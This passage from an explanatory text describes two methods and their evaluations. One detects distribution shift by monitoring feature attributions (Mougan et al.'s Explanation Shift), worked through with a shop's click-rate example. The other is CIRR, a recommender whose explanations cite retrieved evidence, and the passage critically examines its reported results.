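A shop can also use explanations to detect a shift. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, monitor feature attributions, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a linear model, the simplest version is:

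attribution = the feature's weight × (its value − its average value)

Suppose the shop's model predicts a 5% click rate for the backpack, plus 2.5 points if the visitor is a student and another 2.5 if they came through the banner. In August, 60% of visitors are students, and all the students but no other visitors come through the banner, so the average prediction is 8%.

| Visitor | Predicted click rate | Attribution to being a student | Attribution to the banner |
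|---|---|---|---|
| Student, through the banner | 10% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Student, without the banner | 7.5% | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Parent, through the banner | 7.5% | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Parent, without the banner | 5% | −1.5 | −1.5 |

When the banner comes down, its attribution for every student changes from +1.0 to −1.5. Mougan and colleagues detect such changes by training a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones, much as the shop could use a domain classifier on its customers' features. If visitors switch to a new browser and the model doesn't use that information, monitoring only the inputs could raise a false alarm, but the attributions stay the same. If parents who came through the banner replace students who didn't, monitoring only the predictions would miss the change because they stay at 7.5%, but the attributions change.

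Mougan and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They drew 50,000 rows with two unrelated features and 50,000 in which the same features had a correlation of 0.2. Only the relation between the features had changed, so separate tests of each feature found no difference, while tests of the attributions detected the change easily. A classifier trained on both features together could also detect the change, but it gave false alarms when a feature the model didn't use had shifted.

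They then trained a model on 2014 US census data from California to predict whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes, and compared its attributions for that data with those for 2018 data from California and elsewhere. The change was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. Developers can use this to decide what to investigate first, but it doesn't show that the predictions had become less accurate.

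The developers ran these tests themselves, on tables with named features, and say it is an open question whether the method would work for images or text. They also acknowledge that the method, like other monitors that don't use outcomes, can't detect concept shift.

### A recommender that cites its evidence

*CIRR* (Sun, 2025) studies explanations in a recommender under distribution shift. The recommender retrieves evidence about a customer and a product, such as past purchases and product details, and uses it to score the product. A language model then writes an explanation with numbered citations. In one example, the recommender suggests a lens adapter because the customer bought a camera that is compatible with it. Removing the evidence of compatibility lowers the adapter's score by 0.31.

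CIRR uses invariant risk minimization to look for preferences that hold across periods and favors evidence that is similarly relevant in every period. Training also penalizes it for leaving retrieved evidence out of an explanation and for giving nearly the same score when the most important piece of evidence is missing.

Sun tested CIRR on Amazon electronics reviews and movie ratings. In the test with the largest shift, on holiday periods, its NDCG@10 was 5.6% lower than in training, compared with 15.4% for SASRec and 8.7% for another recommender that retrieves evidence. Without the two penalties on explanations, CIRR's average score on the Amazon tests fell from 0.297 to 0.285, so tying explanations to evidence seems to have improved the recommendations as well. It's unclear exactly what shift the tests measure, because Sun describes the Amazon data as divided into quarters in one place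 and into weekdays, weekends and holidays in another.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. CIRR scored 0.82 for faithfulness and the other retrieval-based recommender scored 0.65, but this score measures how much removing key evidence affects the recommendation, which is very close to what CIRR's training rewards. CIRR also cited 87% of the evidence it retrieved, while the other recommender cited 71%. With 20 pieces of evidence per recommendation, CIRR would cite about 17, and a customer might learn more from the best four. Sun doesn't report faithfulness separately for the holiday data, so the results don't show whether the explanations stayed faithful after the shift.

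Sun also asked 50 people to rate explanations from CIRR and other recommenders. CIRR's averaged 4.3 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.1 for how easy they were to understand, significantly higher than the others. But the raters didn't have to tell good recommendations from bad ones, so an explanation that makes people trust a bad recommendation would also get a high rating.

In the harsher October, the shop could recommend the backpack to a student and cite the 10% click rate among students in August. That rate would be real, and removing it would lower the model's score, so the explanation would be faithful even though students no longer wanted the backpack. Putting the date next to the click rate would at least give the manager a reason to check whether the rate was still accurate.
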